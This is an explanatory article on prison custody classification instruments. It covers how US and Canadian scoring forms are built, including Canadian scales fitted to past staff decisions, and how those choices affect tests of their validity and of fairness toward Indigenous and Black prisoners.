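# How prison risk instruments carry forward past custody decisions, and what that does to tests of their fairness

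## How prisons assign custody levels

Prison classification assigns each person in prison a custody level, which determines how much security the prison system puts around them. Most US states have four levels (minimum, medium, close and maximum), though some number them instead of naming them. *Objective Prison Classification* (Hardyman and Austin, 2021), a guide for prison agencies published by the US Department of Justice, pooled studies from 2004 to 2020 and estimated that about 37 per cent of men in US prisons are at minimum custody, 42 per cent at medium and 18 per cent at close or maximum. Women tend to be at lower levels, with 53 per cent at minimum.

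Nearly all of these placements rely on a classification instrument, a scoring form or statistical model that turns facts about a person into a recommended custody level. It estimates the risk of trouble inside prison, chiefly violence, other rule-breaking and escape. Parole boards and probation services use different tools, which estimate the chance of a new crime in the community. Some items appear in both kinds of tool. But in *Findings in Prison Classification and Risk Assessment* (2003), written for the National Institute of Corrections, the Justice Department agency that advises prisons, James Austin warned against using the reoffending tools to set custody levels. Some of their items, such as age at first arrest, do not predict conduct in prison.

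### From admission to reclassification

Staff screen new arrivals immediately for medical needs, suicide risk and any reason to keep them apart from others. The usual standard is to assign a custody score within 30 days. At this initial classification, staff know little about how the person behaves in prison, or nothing if it is a first sentence, so the score is based mainly on the current conviction, criminal record, past escapes, and background facts such as age, schooling and work history. The score indicates a custody level, which in turn indicates a type of prison. Staff at that prison then choose a unit, cell, job and programmes, a step called internal classification.

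Reclassification, the repeat scoring, should take place after six months and at least once a year from then on. Conduct in prison, including the number and type of misconduct reports, work performance and programme participation, now counts for more, and older facts count for less. In an illustration that Austin gave in the National Institute of Corrections brief, an offence worth up to 7 points at admission is worth up to 5 at review, and an escape may stop counting after ten years. This is meant to let people work their way down to lower custody. Otherwise, a person with a serious conviction and a clean prison record can stay at high custody for years. People can also move up quickly, since Hardyman and Austin want staff to rescore a person within 48 hours of a guilty finding on a major disciplinary charge.

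An override places a prisoner at a custody level other than the scored one. Discretionary overrides rest on an official's view of the individual. Exceptional behaviour during an earlier sentence may earn a lower level, and the nature of the offence may lead to a higher one. Mandatory overrides are required by policy, such as a rule that nobody with more than two years to serve may live in a minimum-security unit. Hardyman and Austin give a norm for discretionary overrides of 5 to 15 per cent of a prison population, about half of them upward and half downward.

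In practice, policy overrides can change many custody assignments. *New Mexico Corrections Department (NMCD) External Classification Validation Study* (Severson, Guerin and colleagues, 2024) found overrides on roughly 45 per cent of the classification records in the group of admissions it studied. Policy required 93 per cent of those overrides, and the most common reason for moving someone up was a medical or mental health restriction. New Mexico's lower-security prisons had few mental health services, so people who were ill enough were moved up a level to receive care.

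A person's custody level affects how closely officers supervise them, how freely they can move around, which jobs and courses are open to them and what privileges their unit offers. Only people at low custody can work outside the perimeter. The Prison Policy Initiative, an advocacy group, writes of transfers in New York State that moving to a prison with a lower security classification, more programmes or a location nearer home can improve access to courses and bring more visits. It adds that any transfer can also cut a course short.

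The effect on parole is less direct. Hardyman and Austin hold that a person's documented behaviour should help determine release conditions as well as housing and programme eligibility. A parole board that looks for completed courses and a clean record will probably view someone more favourably if their prison offered the courses. This is an inference about how boards work, however, and it does not establish how much custody level alone changes the odds of release.

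### Why scoring replaced staff judgement

In the nineteenth century, US prisons sorted people by age, sex, mental illness and whether they had offended before. Reformers later brought in a medical model, in which staff diagnosed a prisoner's problems and prescribed treatment. Officials still decided placement by their own judgment, with no common standard, so two people with the same history could end up in very different prisons.

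In the 1970s, prisoners sued over how prisons assigned custody levels. *Revalidating External Prison Classification Systems* (Hardyman, Austin and Tulloch, 2002) reports that the plaintiffs argued that the lack of an objective system contributed to unconstitutional conditions, and that the courts required officials to classify people by risk, using reliable and valid criteria. Serious riots early in the decade added to the pressure for change. The number of people in state and federal prisons then rose from about 196,000 in 1970 to 1.3 million at the start of the 2000s, and legislators wanted a better way to forecast how many beds of each kind to build.

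Before 1980, only California and the Federal Bureau of Prisons used objective scoring systems to assign custody levels. In 2003, Austin wrote for the National Institute of Corrections that virtually all 50 states used them. Such systems have also spread across Canada, Europe, New Zealand and Australia.

"Objective" has a narrow meaning here and refers in large part to reliability, meaning that different staff members given the same file should reach the same result. The usual test has a second person rescore a sample of cases, and the instrument passes if the two agree on each item in at least 80 per cent of cases and on the overall level in at least 90 per cent. A form can pass that test and still measure the wrong things. The courts had also asked for valid criteria, and the record on validity is patchier. Austin complained in 2003 that many jurisdictions had put instruments into use without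 proper testing, some by adopting another agency's. New Mexico brought in its current forms that year, and nobody checked them against misconduct until Severson and colleagues did so two decades later.

### A points form, and where the points come from

Most of the older instruments are additive. Staff add up the points for each answer on the form, and cut-offs divide the totals into levels. An invented form with four items shows how this works.

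| Item | Points |
|---|---|
| Severity of current offence | low 1, moderate 3, high 5 |
| Violence during an earlier prison term | none 0, any 4 |
| Earlier felony convictions | none 0, one 1, two or more 2 |
| Age | under 25: 3; 25 to 39: 1; 40 or over: −1 |

A total of 4 or less means minimum custody, 5 to 9 medium, and 10 or more maximum. A 23-year-old man with a robbery conviction (high severity), one earlier felony and no previous time in prison scores 5 + 0 + 1 + 3 = 9, which is medium. If the designers had made a high-severity offence worth 6 points, he would have scored 10 and gone to maximum with the same record.

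A year later staff score him again. Suppose the reclassification form gives a high-severity offence only 3 points and replaces the item on earlier prison violence with one on misconduct in the past twelve months: −3 for a clean year, 1 for a single upheld report, and 4 for more. With a clean year he scores 3 − 3 + 1 + 3 = 4 and moves to minimum. With one upheld report he scores 8 and stays at medium. If an officer sees him arguing in the dinner queue in an otherwise clean year, settling it informally lets him move to minimum, while a report that is upheld adds four points and keeps him at medium. This is why it matters to distinguish recorded misconduct, meaning rule-breaking that staff noticed, wrote up and upheld, from all the rule-breaking that took place.

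Real forms are longer but work the same way. New Mexico's has eight items at admission, with totals from −1 to 32, and nine at reclassification, with totals from −7 to 21. The cut-offs differ for men and women. Anyone who scores more than 9 points combined on the items for institutional violence, current conviction and escape history goes to Level IV, the most restrictive, regardless of the rest of the form.

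Designers choose how many points each factor adds, such as 5 for a robbery and 3 for youth, by expert consensus, by fitting the points to past staff decisions, or by fitting them to prisoners' later conduct.

Consensus is the traditional way to design a custody classification form, and Hardyman and Austin still recommend it for a first draft. A committee of security, health, programmes, legal and research staff agrees on the items, points and cut-offs, then tests the draft on a sample of prisoners. New Mexico's designers relied on professional judgement and expert consultation in 2003. Such forms reflect both beliefs about risk and policy. In his brief for the National Institute of Corrections, Austin listed items that have little or no power to predict misconduct but strongly affect custody levels: detainers (requests from another authority to hold the person), drug and alcohol use, escape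 history, sentence length, severity of the offence and time left to serve. He did not want agencies to drop them all. He noted that very few people convicted of murder become management problems or escape, but that when one does, the press and politicians hold the agency responsible. The points for severity therefore give the agency some protection by keeping people convicted of serious offences in stricter custody.

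Designers can also calculate an instrument's weights from past staff decisions instead of having a committee set them. They take a large set of old cases, record the facts of each and the level that staff chose, and find the weights whose totals most closely reproduce those choices. The target, the outcome that the instrument is supposed to match, is then the staff decision, and the natural measure of success is concordance, the share of cases in which the scored level and the staff's level agree. Canada's federal security scales are the best-known example. The method is attractive because it makes decisions more consistent. A well-fitted instrument assigns the level that experienced staff would usually have chosen, without the variation between officers. It also reproduces the usual patterns in those decisions, including any habit of treating one group more severely.

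When designers fit the weights to later conduct, they follow a group of prisoners for a set period, see who goes on to have recorded misconduct, and give the most weight to the facts that best separate those people from the rest. Regression and machine learning both do this, and either can produce a simple points form or a model too complicated to work out by hand. Designers usually still rely on some judgement. For a Nebraska instrument, Hamilton and Kigerl (2016) built models of infraction risk, then had a panel of prison staff review the draft, partly to win users' trust, and made feasible adjustments before settling the final version. That version gave a category of infraction risk, leaving the department to set custody levels from those categories under its policy guidelines. Readers therefore cannot always tell from a published form how its weights were chosen, and Pennsylvania keeps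 its instrument confidential, so outsiders cannot see the weights at all.

### Validity, AUC, calibration and over-classification

A score is valid if it measures what it is meant to measure. An item has face validity if it looks sensible to the people who use it, and predictive validity if people who score higher on it later break more rules. According to Austin, escape history has high face validity but little predictive validity.

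The AUC (area under the curve) measures how well a score ranks people. It is the chance that a randomly chosen person who went on to have recorded misconduct had a higher score than a randomly chosen person who did not. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1.0 is a perfect ranking.

A model is well calibrated if the risks it predicts match how often misconduct occurs. Of the people it gives a 20 per cent chance of misconduct, about 20 in every 100 should commit it. A model can rank people perfectly and still be badly calibrated, for instance if it predicts twice the actual risk for everyone.

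Over-classification is placement at a higher custody level than the person's risk warrants. Hardyman and Austin describe it as a false positive, someone classed as high-risk who then does not behave that way, but this is hard to apply to individuals because serious misconduct is rare. Across the agencies they reviewed, the rate of predatory infractions, such as assault, extortion or possession of a weapon, averaged about 8 per 100 men a year. Even in a unit with three times that rate, at least three men in four would have none in a year, and that would not prove they were misplaced. Over-classification does not always start with the score. The Nebraska Center for Justice Research (NCJR, 2024) traced its growth in that state to crowding, because people could not move to other levels when they should have if those levels had no free beds.

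All of these measures compare the instrument with something else, and the choice of comparison can determine the result. Hardyman and colleagues reviewed Wisconsin's system and reported no racial bias because equal proportions of Black and white prisoners were placed at each level. That comparison did not account for risk. In the same review, they called the validity of the risk assessment questionable and judged that the system over-classified many people. A system can place equal proportions at each level and still place both groups too high. It can also be unfair to one group, if that group's members posed less risk but went to maximum just as often.

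Most formal fairness measures take conduct into account, for example by checking whether the same score goes with the same rate of misconduct in each group. But they rely on recorded misconduct, and prison staff decide what gets recorded. If officers watch one group more closely and write its members up for things they let pass in others, an instrument fitted to those records will give that group higher scores. The group will also keep receiving more reports, so a check of scores against reports will find that they agree. It is therefore unclear what a fairness test measures when the instrument repeats earlier judgements and the evidence for testing it comes from the same institution.

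## Instruments fitted to staff decisions: Canada's security scales

Canada's federal prisons hold people serving sentences of two years or more. The Corrections and Conditional Release Act of 1992 requires Correctional Service of Canada, which runs the prisons, to place each person in minimum, medium or maximum custody and to keep restrictions as light as safety allows. Staff must consider how the person is likely to behave in prison, how likely they are to escape, and how dangerous they would be to the public if they did.

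Three scored scales inform the decision. The Custody Rating Scale covers initial classification for men and women. The Security Reclassification Scale has covered men's later reviews since 1998, and the Security Reclassification Scale for Women has covered women's since June 2005. Each scale gives a recommended security level, and caseworkers who choose another must explain why. The women's reclassification scale is the best place to start, because its designers published each step of its construction and used staff decisions as the target throughout.

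### Building the women's scale

Before 2005, caseworkers reviewed women's custody levels by structured judgement. They rated three risks as low, moderate or high, and a policy rule turned most combinations of ratings into a level. Blanchette and Taylor (2005) describe how they built a scale to reproduce those levels from facts on file in *Development and Field-Test of a Gender-Informed Security Reclassification Scale for Women Offenders*.

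The researchers took 285 past reviews of 172 women and collected 176 variables, from criminal history and drug use to progress in programmes, recent incidents and social support. They numbered the levels staff had chosen from 1 (minimum) to 3 (maximum) and discarded every variable that lacked a clear correlation with that number (p < .01), which left 39. They also dropped variables on which nearly everyone scored alike, then ran a forward stepwise regression, which adds one variable at a time for as long as the fit improves. The regression selected nine variables that together explained 57 per cent of the variance in staff levels. The researchers turned these into a points form, ranked the reviews by score and put the cut-offs where the scale agreed with staff most often.

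None of this used data on what a woman did after her review. A fact that staff ignored would have dropped out at the first step even if it predicted misconduct well, while one they cared about could stay in even if it predicted nothing. The nine items show some of both effects. The weights in the table below add up to 32.5, the difference between the lowest and highest possible scores, so each weight is the most that one item can change the total. The last column gives each item's correlation with any recorded misconduct in a later group of 580 reviews, adjusted for how long each woman was at risk.

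| Item | Weight | Correlation with later misconduct |
|---|---|---|
| Involuntary segregation since the last review | 6.45 | .23 |
| Progress and motivation on the correctional plan | 5.60 | .13 |
| Serious disciplinary offences | 5.50 | .30 |
| Number of recorded incidents | 5.00 | .41 |
| Successful escorted temporary absences | 2.55 | .09 |
| Incident history from the Custody Rating Scale | 2.55 | .18 |
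| Most recent pay level | 2.10 | −.01 |
| Ever unlawfully at large | 1.45 | −.03 |
| Family contact | 1.30 | .12 |

Progress on the correctional plan carries more weight than recorded incidents, although it correlates about a third as strongly with later misconduct. Pay level and a history of being unlawfully at large (such as escaping or failing to report to a parole officer) have almost no correlation with misconduct. If the designers had fitted the form to later conduct, they would probably have dropped both items and given recorded incidents the most points.

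Blanchette and Taylor included candidate variables that researchers consider particularly relevant to women, such as parenting, self-injury and mental health. The finished scale was still very similar to the men's, and they concluded that there was little evidence for gender-specific predictors. Their method gives that conclusion only limited support. It showed that staff considered much the same things when setting women's and men's security levels, but it could not show whether those things drove women's conduct.

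### The field test

From July 2000 to June 2003, staff filled in the new scale straight after making their usual decision, so the scale could not influence that decision. The study covered 580 reviews of 323 women, 97 per cent of all women's reviews in the period. The scale gave the same level that staff had chosen in 68 per cent of cases. About 35 per cent would have matched by chance, given the proportions at each level, so agreement was well above chance but far from complete.

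Blanchette and Taylor prefer a figure of 72 per cent to 68 per cent. The scale has a margin of 10 per cent around each cut-off, within which staff may choose either level. In 26 cases inside that margin, the scale's level differed from the staff decision, and Blanchette and Taylor changed it to match. That change accounts for the whole increase.

Where the scale and staff disagreed, the scale was usually more lenient. With the margin applied, it recommended a lower level than staff in 20 per cent of cases and a higher one in 8 per cent. Using it without overrides would have cut the number of reviews ending in maximum custody by about a fifth and raised the number ending in minimum by 28 per cent. One possible reason is that the scale kept some of the leniency of the earlier staff decisions it was built on. In those reviews, staff lowered the woman's level 54 per cent of the time and raised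 it 25 per cent of the time, while in the field test they lowered it in about 22 per cent of reviews and raised it in another 22 per cent.

The field test then compared both sets of levels with what happened over the next three months, for the 400 reviews where the woman stayed in the institution that long. For minor misconduct the AUC was .73 for the scale and .67 for staff, a statistically significant difference. For major misconduct it was .73 for the scale and .72 for staff. The 26 adjusted cases account for part of the scale's AUC, but without the margin its AUC for minor misconduct was still .72. So a form built only to imitate caseworkers ranked women better than the caseworkers did for minor misconduct and about equally well for major misconduct.

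### Why a copy can beat the judge

Psychologists had already found this result elsewhere. In *Man Versus Model of Man* (1970), Lewis Goldberg used data from 29 clinicians who had judged from personality test scores whether 861 patients were psychotic or neurotic. He fitted a linear model to each clinician's judgements. On average, the clinicians' judgements correlated .28 with the patients' actual diagnoses, and the models' predictions correlated .31. Robyn Dawes found the same in *A Case Study of Graduate Admissions* (1971). A simple formula that imitated the admissions committee of the University of Oregon's psychology department predicted how staff would later rate the students better than the committee's own ratings did. Dawes called the method bootstrapping.

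A judge's decisions mix a policy with noise. Judges get tired, or give too much weight to the last case they saw, so the same file can get a different answer on another day. A model fitted to hundreds of decisions keeps the average weight given to each fact and leaves out the day-to-day variation. The method also let the prison service build a scale without first settling what the "true" custody level was.

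Copying past decisions had another attraction, which was openness more than accuracy. In the early 1970s the US Board of Parole had no written policy on how long people should serve. Don Gottfredson, Leslie Wilkins and colleagues studied the board's past decisions and described the result in *Making Paroling Policy Explicit* (1975). They drew up a grid that set the seriousness of the offence against the person's chance of success on parole, and filled each cell with the range of months the board usually required. Examiners could go outside the range if they gave reasons. The grid recorded the board's existing policy, which the researchers did not have to agree with, in a form that members and critics could read, dispute and change.

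Unlike the prison scales, the psychological studies also had a separate outcome against which to check both the judges and the models of them. *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models* (Dawes, 1979) reports that models fitted directly to Goldberg's diagnoses reached a correlation of .46, compared with .31 for models of the judges. Adding up the standardised test scores with equal weights gave .34, so the judges' particular weights contributed little. Most of the benefit came from choosing relevant facts and adding them up the same way every time. A designer with a trustworthy outcome would do better to fit the model to that outcome, but Canada's designers had some reason to use staff decisions instead. The statutory test combines conduct, escape and public danger, escapes are rare, and no single record covers all three, but staff decisions did at least take them together.

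### What happens to a bias that staff share

A bias that most staff share does not average out, but how much of it reaches the scale depends on what the form records. Suppose staff decisions follow y = w·x + b·g + e, where x is a fact on file, w is the weight staff give it, g is 1 for members of a group that staff treat more severely and 0 for everyone else, b is the extra severity, and e is random variation. The scale does not record group membership, so the designers fit y to x alone. With enough cases, e averages out and the weight on x approaches w + b·d, where d measures how strongly x is associated with group membership.

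In an invented example, staff tend to place Indigenous women half a security level too high, and Indigenous women have less family contact because their homes are further from the prison. Low family contact then appears to matter more to staff than it does, so the fitted scale gives it extra points. Those points raise the score of every woman with few visits, but most of the penalty falls on Indigenous women. If no item on the form differs between the groups, d is zero and the scale cannot reproduce the half level. The bias then becomes part of the unexplained variance, along with the effects of officers' moods, and the scale is fairer than the staff decisions it was fitted to.

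The field test of the women's scale gives limited evidence on whether a scale fitted to staff decisions reproduces the group differences in those decisions. Before their reviews, Aboriginal and non-Aboriginal women differed significantly in custody level (a chi-square of 9.3). The scale placed 29 per cent of Aboriginal cases and 24 per cent of the others at maximum, and 23 and 31 per cent respectively at minimum. Blanchette and Taylor report that difference as not significant, and the published counts give a chi-square of about 4.6. The gap was therefore smaller in the scale's levels than in the levels the women already held, which is consistent with the scale reproducing only part of it. A gap remained, but these figures cannot separate a difference in risk from one inherited from earlier staff decisions, since two of the most heavily weighted items, segregation and correctional-plan progress,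 are decided or rated by staff.

### Later checks, and the men's scale

Blanchette and Taylor expected agreement between staff and the scale to rise by at least ten percentage points once staff had the scale in front of them when they decided. That seems not to have happened. Gobeil (2008), in *Revalidation of the Security Reclassification Scale for Women (SRSW)*, examined the 443 reviews completed between June 2005 and February 2007 and found high rates of disagreement even after allowing for the discretionary margin. Caseworkers mostly recommended higher security than the scale did, citing reasons such as behaviour, attitude or too little progress in programmes. They were adding severity for qualities the form already scored in part, and this made their recommendations worse than the scale's at predicting both misconduct and parole.

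A decade later, in 2018, the agency published *An assessment of the reliability and validity of the security reclassification scale*, which covered 645 reviews of 499 women from 2014 to 2017. Staff still departed from the scale more often than the usual guidelines recommend, and they often cited current behaviour and attitude. Both the scale's levels and the final levels had a moderate to strong relation to later institutional offences, and the share of women recommended for each level did not vary significantly by Indigenous identity.

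There is good but indirect evidence that the men's reclassification scale was also fitted to staff decisions. Blanchette and Taylor call the development of the women's scale "a parallel process" to the men's, and say both scales were meant to give structure to staff recommendations. The early evidence they cite for the men's scale is likewise its agreement with staff decisions and with other risk ratings. They do not say explicitly that the men's weights came from a regression on the security levels staff assigned, though this is the natural reading.

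A newer change to the men's scale is better documented. When the agency removed the item on segregation, Farrell MacDonald, Smeth and colleagues (2019), in *Adjustment of the Security Reclassification Scale (SRS)*, had to find new cut-offs for the shorter form. They chose the ones that agreed best with the levels the old form had given. The two forms agreed in 88.8 per cent of assessments, while 5.7 per cent moved up and 5.5 per cent moved down. So if the 1998 scale copied staff decisions, the current one copies them indirectly. They later found that the new form predicted disciplinary charges, but they had not used charges to set the cut-offs.

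Staff follow the men's scale more closely than the women's. *Revalidation of the Security Reclassification Scale (SRS)* (2018), a study by the agency's researchers, examined 6,281 assessments made with the men's scale. Staff chose a different security level from the one the scale recommended in about 15 per cent of them, and more than two-thirds of those changes were to a lower level.

### The Custody Rating Scale, 1987 to 2023

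The scale used at admission is older, and it is harder to tell what outcome it was fitted to. According to Correctional Service of Canada's *Custody Rating Scale (CRS) Validation and Revalidations*, a digest of twenty studies, the designers of the 1987 model wanted "a better estimate of the best placement of inmates". They started with instruments from other jurisdictions and tested the factors those had in common, such as offence severity, sentence length and earlier violence. *An Operational Review of the Custody Rating Scale* (Luciani, Motiuk and Nafekh, 1996) adds that most of the weights and cut-offs came from a 1987 sample of federal prisoners, and that policy set some of the others. For example, the designers gave offence severity enough weight that no one with a life sentence would start at minimum security. None of these accounts identifies the outcome used to set the statistical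 weights, so it is safer to call the scale a mixture of staff practice and policy than a pure copy of staff decisions.

The designers set the scale's cut-offs to put 15 per cent of people at minimum, 73 per cent at medium and 12 per cent at maximum, rather than to match staff decisions or people's conduct. By March 1995, when Luciani and colleagues studied 6,745 people, the scale was rating 27 per cent minimum, 68 per cent medium and 5 per cent maximum, while staff were placing 24, 68 and 8 per cent at those levels. Luciani and colleagues recommended new cut-offs that would give 20, 70 and 10 per cent. In their sample, this would have raised the number rated maximum from about 340 to about 675 with no change in anybody's record. They presented this control over the distribution as an advantage of an objective scale, and it does help with planning beds. But it also means that a "maximum" rating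 depends partly on how many people the scale is meant to place at that level, and only partly on a person's risk.

The scale combines an Institutional Adjustment sub-scale of five items, such as earlier incidents, escapes and drug use, with a Security Risk sub-scale of seven, such as earlier convictions, offence severity and sentence length. Each produces a security level, and the higher of the two counts. In the 1995 sample, Institutional Adjustment rated 94 per cent of people as minimum, while Security Risk rated only 28 per cent as minimum. The final distribution therefore followed Security Risk almost entirely, and Luciani and colleagues remarked that Institutional Adjustment contributed little apart from adding some people to maximum.

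Agreement between the scale and staff has changed little over three decades. It was 74.3 per cent in the 1989 report on the pilot in the Quebec and Pacific regions. Luciani and colleagues reported 74 per cent for 1995, about 11 points above the rate in the earlier reviews they used for comparison. The difference may arise because some studies compared the scale with officers' recommendations and others with the place where the person ended up. Grant and Luciani (1998), in *Security Classification Using the Custody Rating Scale*, found 74 per cent for 1997, with 14 per cent of people placed higher than their score indicated and 12 per cent lower. *Concordance Between the Custody Rating Scale (CRS) and Offender Security Level (OSL)* reports 74 per cent for men admitted on a new sentence between 2013 and 2019, and 69 per cent for men returning after a revoked release.

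Unlike the 68 per cent in the women's field test, these figures come from scales already in use, when staff know the recommendation before they decide and have to justify departing from it. Concordance then reflects both how well the scale matches their judgement and how far they defer to it, and the total does not show how much each contributes.

In 2023 the agency tested the scale on everyone admitted from 2013/14 to 2018/19. Its main report, *Revalidation of the Custody Rating Scale for Men Offenders*, has companion reports on Indigenous men, Black men (the first such study for that group), non-Indigenous women and Indigenous women. The researchers tested how well the scale's level and the level staff finally chose each predicted two outcomes later in the sentence: involvement in a security or behavioural incident, and a guilty finding on a disciplinary charge. The table gives AUCs for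 people admitted on a new sentence.

| Group | People | Incident: scale | Incident: staff | Charge: scale | Charge: staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All men | 23,007 | .698 | .696 | .697 | .688 |
| Indigenous men | 5,967 | .700 | .682 | .683 | .661 |
| Black men | 1,813 | .697 | .691 | .702 | .684 |
| Non-Indigenous women | 1,414 | .643 | .720 | .660 | .744 |
| Indigenous women | 708 | .641 | .711 | .675 | .730 |

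The agency calls an AUC of .698 "acceptable" and one of .700 "good", but the difference is too small to matter. For men, the scale predicts as well as staff or slightly better. For women, staff predict clearly better, by .055 to .084, the opposite of what Goldberg and Dawes found. A plausible explanation is that the scale's weights came from a mostly male population and that staff adjust for what it gets wrong about women. But the security level staff choose also determines where a woman lives and how closely officers watch her. Both could add incidents to her record and make the staff's forecast look more accurate than it was. The scale's recommendation has that advantage only where staff follow it. For people readmitted after a revoked release, the AUCs fall to between about .55 and .61 for every group, not far above the .50 expected from guessing.

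AUCs do not show whether a security level means the same thing across groups. In the 2023 reports, 44 per cent of Indigenous women rated minimum on a new sentence later had an upheld charge, compared with 27 per cent of non-Indigenous women. At medium, the figures were 72 and 52 per cent. At face value, the scale is too lenient towards Indigenous women, because more of them had upheld charges at the same rating. But if officers charge Indigenous women more readily for the same conduct, a neutral or even overly severe scale could produce the same figures. The reports do not test whether officers do this.

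### Webster and Doob against the prison service

Two decades earlier, in *Classification Without Validity or Equity* (2004), the criminologists Cheryl Webster and Anthony Doob had reanalysed the agency's own validation data on women. They argued that the Custody Rating Scale was not a valid predictor for women, and that it placed Aboriginal women at higher security levels than their conduct in prison justified. A central piece of evidence was that the Security Risk sub-scale did not predict misconduct in prison.

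Blanchette and Motiuk, researchers at the agency, replied in the same journal within months. In *Taking down the straw man*, they pointed out that the other sub-scale did predict incidents, with correlations of .39 for violent and .47 for non-violent ones. They wrote that Security Risk measures the danger a person would pose to the public and was not meant to predict misconduct. They also objected that Webster and Doob had collected no new data, and that classification is legally based on the statute and its regulations, with the scale as one aid among several.

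Part of that reply is fair, since a measure of public danger should not have to predict fights in prison. But Security Risk is the sub-scale that settled most people's levels in the 1995 sample. If the same holds for women, the part of the form that best predicts their conduct in prison seldom decides their custody level, and Security Risk has to be validated against some other outcome. The closest one available is conduct after release. Grant and Luciani report that the agency suspended the conditional release of 84 per cent of people whom the scale had rated maximum, 61 per cent of those rated medium and 41 per cent of those rated minimum. That supports a link with risk in the community, though suspension is another decision by officials.

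In their rejoinder, Webster and Doob wrote that when items have no predictive validity, "methodological standards demand that they be dropped from the instrument". Responding to this point the next year, Blanchette and Taylor reported that their own item on being unlawfully at large predicted nothing, but they kept it. It was one of only two items that touched on escape, which the law requires staff to consider, and removing it might have led staff to override the scale more often. Webster and Doob treat a custody scale as a forecast, so for them an item that predicts nothing only treats people differently for no reason. The agency also treats the scale as a way to apply policy consistently, and by that standard an item can be good even if it predicts nothing. An instrument fitted to staff decisions will nearly always look better when judged on consistency than on prediction.

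The agency's later studies supported the scale. *Use of the custody rating scale with male offenders* (Gobeil, 2011) concluded that the results did not support the claim that the scale over-classified Aboriginal men. *Revalidation of the custody rating scale for aboriginal and non-aboriginal women offenders* (Barnum and Gobeil, 2012) found no evidence that it over-classified Aboriginal women. A 2014 attempt to reweight the items for women improved the scale slightly for non-Aboriginal women and less for Aboriginal women, but reweighting can do little if the items themselves are unsuitable.

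### The Supreme Court and the Auditor General

Jeffrey Ewert, a Métis man serving life sentences, took the agency to court over its use of five other instruments, which assess psychopathy and the risk of reoffending. He argued that nobody had shown them to be valid for Indigenous people. In *Ewert v. Canada* (2018), a majority of the Supreme Court of Canada held that the agency had broken its statutory duty to take all reasonable steps to keep its information about prisoners accurate. The agency had known about the concern for years and had kept using the tools without doing the research to resolve it. The court rejected Ewert's constitutional claims and did not find that the tools were biased.

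None of the custody scales was among the five instruments in the ruling, but the duty covers any information the agency uses about a prisoner, so the reasoning plausibly extends to a custody score. The ruling calls for research into whether an instrument works for Indigenous people, and the separate 2023 reports do this kind of research. Such research leaves a gap for an instrument derived from staff decisions, because agreement with staff is not evidence of accuracy if staff are the suspected source of the error. Testing the instrument against recorded incidents and charges helps only as far as staff record them evenly.

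In *Systemic Barriers* (2022), the Auditor General of Canada examined the combined results of the scale and staff decisions. Indigenous and Black people went to maximum custody on admission at about twice the rate of others. Among women whom the scale had rated minimum, staff overrides moved about half of the Indigenous women to a higher level, compared with about a quarter of the non-Indigenous women. The Auditor General recommended that the agency review the scale and its use with the help of outside experts.

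The Auditor General's figure covers only the women rated minimum, while the 2023 report on Indigenous women covers all new admissions. In the 2023 report, staff placed 15 per cent of new admissions above the scale's rating and 15 per cent below it, almost exactly as for non-Indigenous women. The two findings are compatible because increases at the bottom of the scale can be offset by decreases higher up. That overall balance does not help a woman who would otherwise have started in minimum custody. The higher rate at maximum is harder to interpret. It could come from the scale's items, from staff decisions, or from real differences in risk, and the Auditor General's comparison of placement rates does not take later conduct into account.

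### When segregation is the target

Some scales are designed to predict a staff decision. One such decision is segregation, in which staff separate a person from other prisoners, often in a cell for most of the day. In *Developing and Validating a Tool to Predict Placements in Administrative Segregation* (2019), Leslie Helmus and colleagues built a scale to predict segregation for people entering Canada's federal prisons. Ryan Labrecque and Paula Smith described a similar instrument in *Reducing Institutional Disorder* (2019). Both teams wanted to find people at high risk of segregation early in the sentence and offer them help that might prevent it.

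For that purpose, a staff decision is the right target, because the placement itself is the harm to be avoided. Someone whom officers are likely to segregate unfairly needs help as much as someone whose conduct will justify segregation, so correcting the scale for bias would make it worse at identifying who needs help. Using the same score to set custody levels would be harmful, because it would raise the level of people whom staff are inclined to segregate, whatever their conduct. The women's reclassification scale is somewhat similar, since involuntary segregation is its most heavily weighted item.

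A scale fitted to staff decisions also depends on the law that defines those decisions. In 2019, the year both papers appeared, Parliament abolished administrative segregation in federal prisons and replaced it with structured intervention units, which have different rules on time out of the cell and on outside review. A scale fitted to the old segregation placements therefore predicts a decision that staff no longer make.

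## Testing a confidential tool through a copy: Pennsylvania

Canada's prison service published the items, weights and cut-offs of its women's scale, so critics could dispute them one by one. Pennsylvania keeps the points on its custody form secret. To study the form from outside, Dhar, Massaro and colleagues (2021), in *Uncertainty in Criminal Justice Algorithms*, built a copy by training a model on the form's past outputs. They found large racial gaps in custody levels and concluded that the tool is unfair. The gaps are clear in the records, but a copy can test only part of what "unfair" usually means.

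### What the department has disclosed

Pennsylvania adopted the Pennsylvania Additive Classification Tool (PACT), a points form based on a National Institute of Corrections model, in 1991. In *Prison Classification Systems* (2000), James Austin told state legislators that he had helped develop the tool and described it as validated. Under the policy in the Pennsylvania Department of Corrections' *Reception and Classification* (2011), staff use the tool to classify everyone committed to the department and assign the matching custody level.

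The department's chief of classification gave a fuller account at the same hearing (Harrison, 2000, *Testimony before the House Judiciary Committee's Subcommittee on Crime and Corrections*). The department uses two forms, and neither includes race. The initial classification form has nine items: severity of the current offence, severity of criminal history, escape history, institutional adjustment, number of earlier commitments, time to expected release, age, marital status and employment. The annual reclassification form has ten. It keeps current offence, criminal history, escape history and age, and adds past violence in prison, the number of disciplinary reports, the most severe recent report, and ratings for programmes, work and housing.

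The points place a person in level 2 (minimum), 3 (medium) or 4 (close). Staff assign level 1 (community corrections) and level 5 (maximum) on other grounds. Disciplinary problems, for example, can put someone in level 5.

Harrison said that a committee first picked items that looked predictive, taking into account what the public considers important. The department then tried the form on a sample of prisoners and kept the items that best matched their misconduct records. However, in an early evaluation, *Understanding Why Inmates Are Misclassified*, Alexander and Austin (1994) found that offence severity and time to release were on the form for policy reasons and did little to predict misconduct. Austin found the same in 2003. Alexander and Austin also published the score ranges used at admission: 1 to 13 for minimum, 14 to 22 for medium and 24 to 49 for close.

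The points for each answer remain secret. In 2020 Charles Picarella, a prisoner, asked for the scoring instrument under the state's open records law, and the department sent him its policy with the scoring manual removed. An official argued that prisoners who knew the scoring could manipulate their custody level and so be considered for parole or outside work when they should not be. Picarella replied that staff fill in the form from court and prison records that prisoners cannot alter. In *C. Picarella, Jr. v. DOC (OOR)*, Judge Fizzano Cannon (2021) ruled for the department, as her court had in 1997 and 2011.

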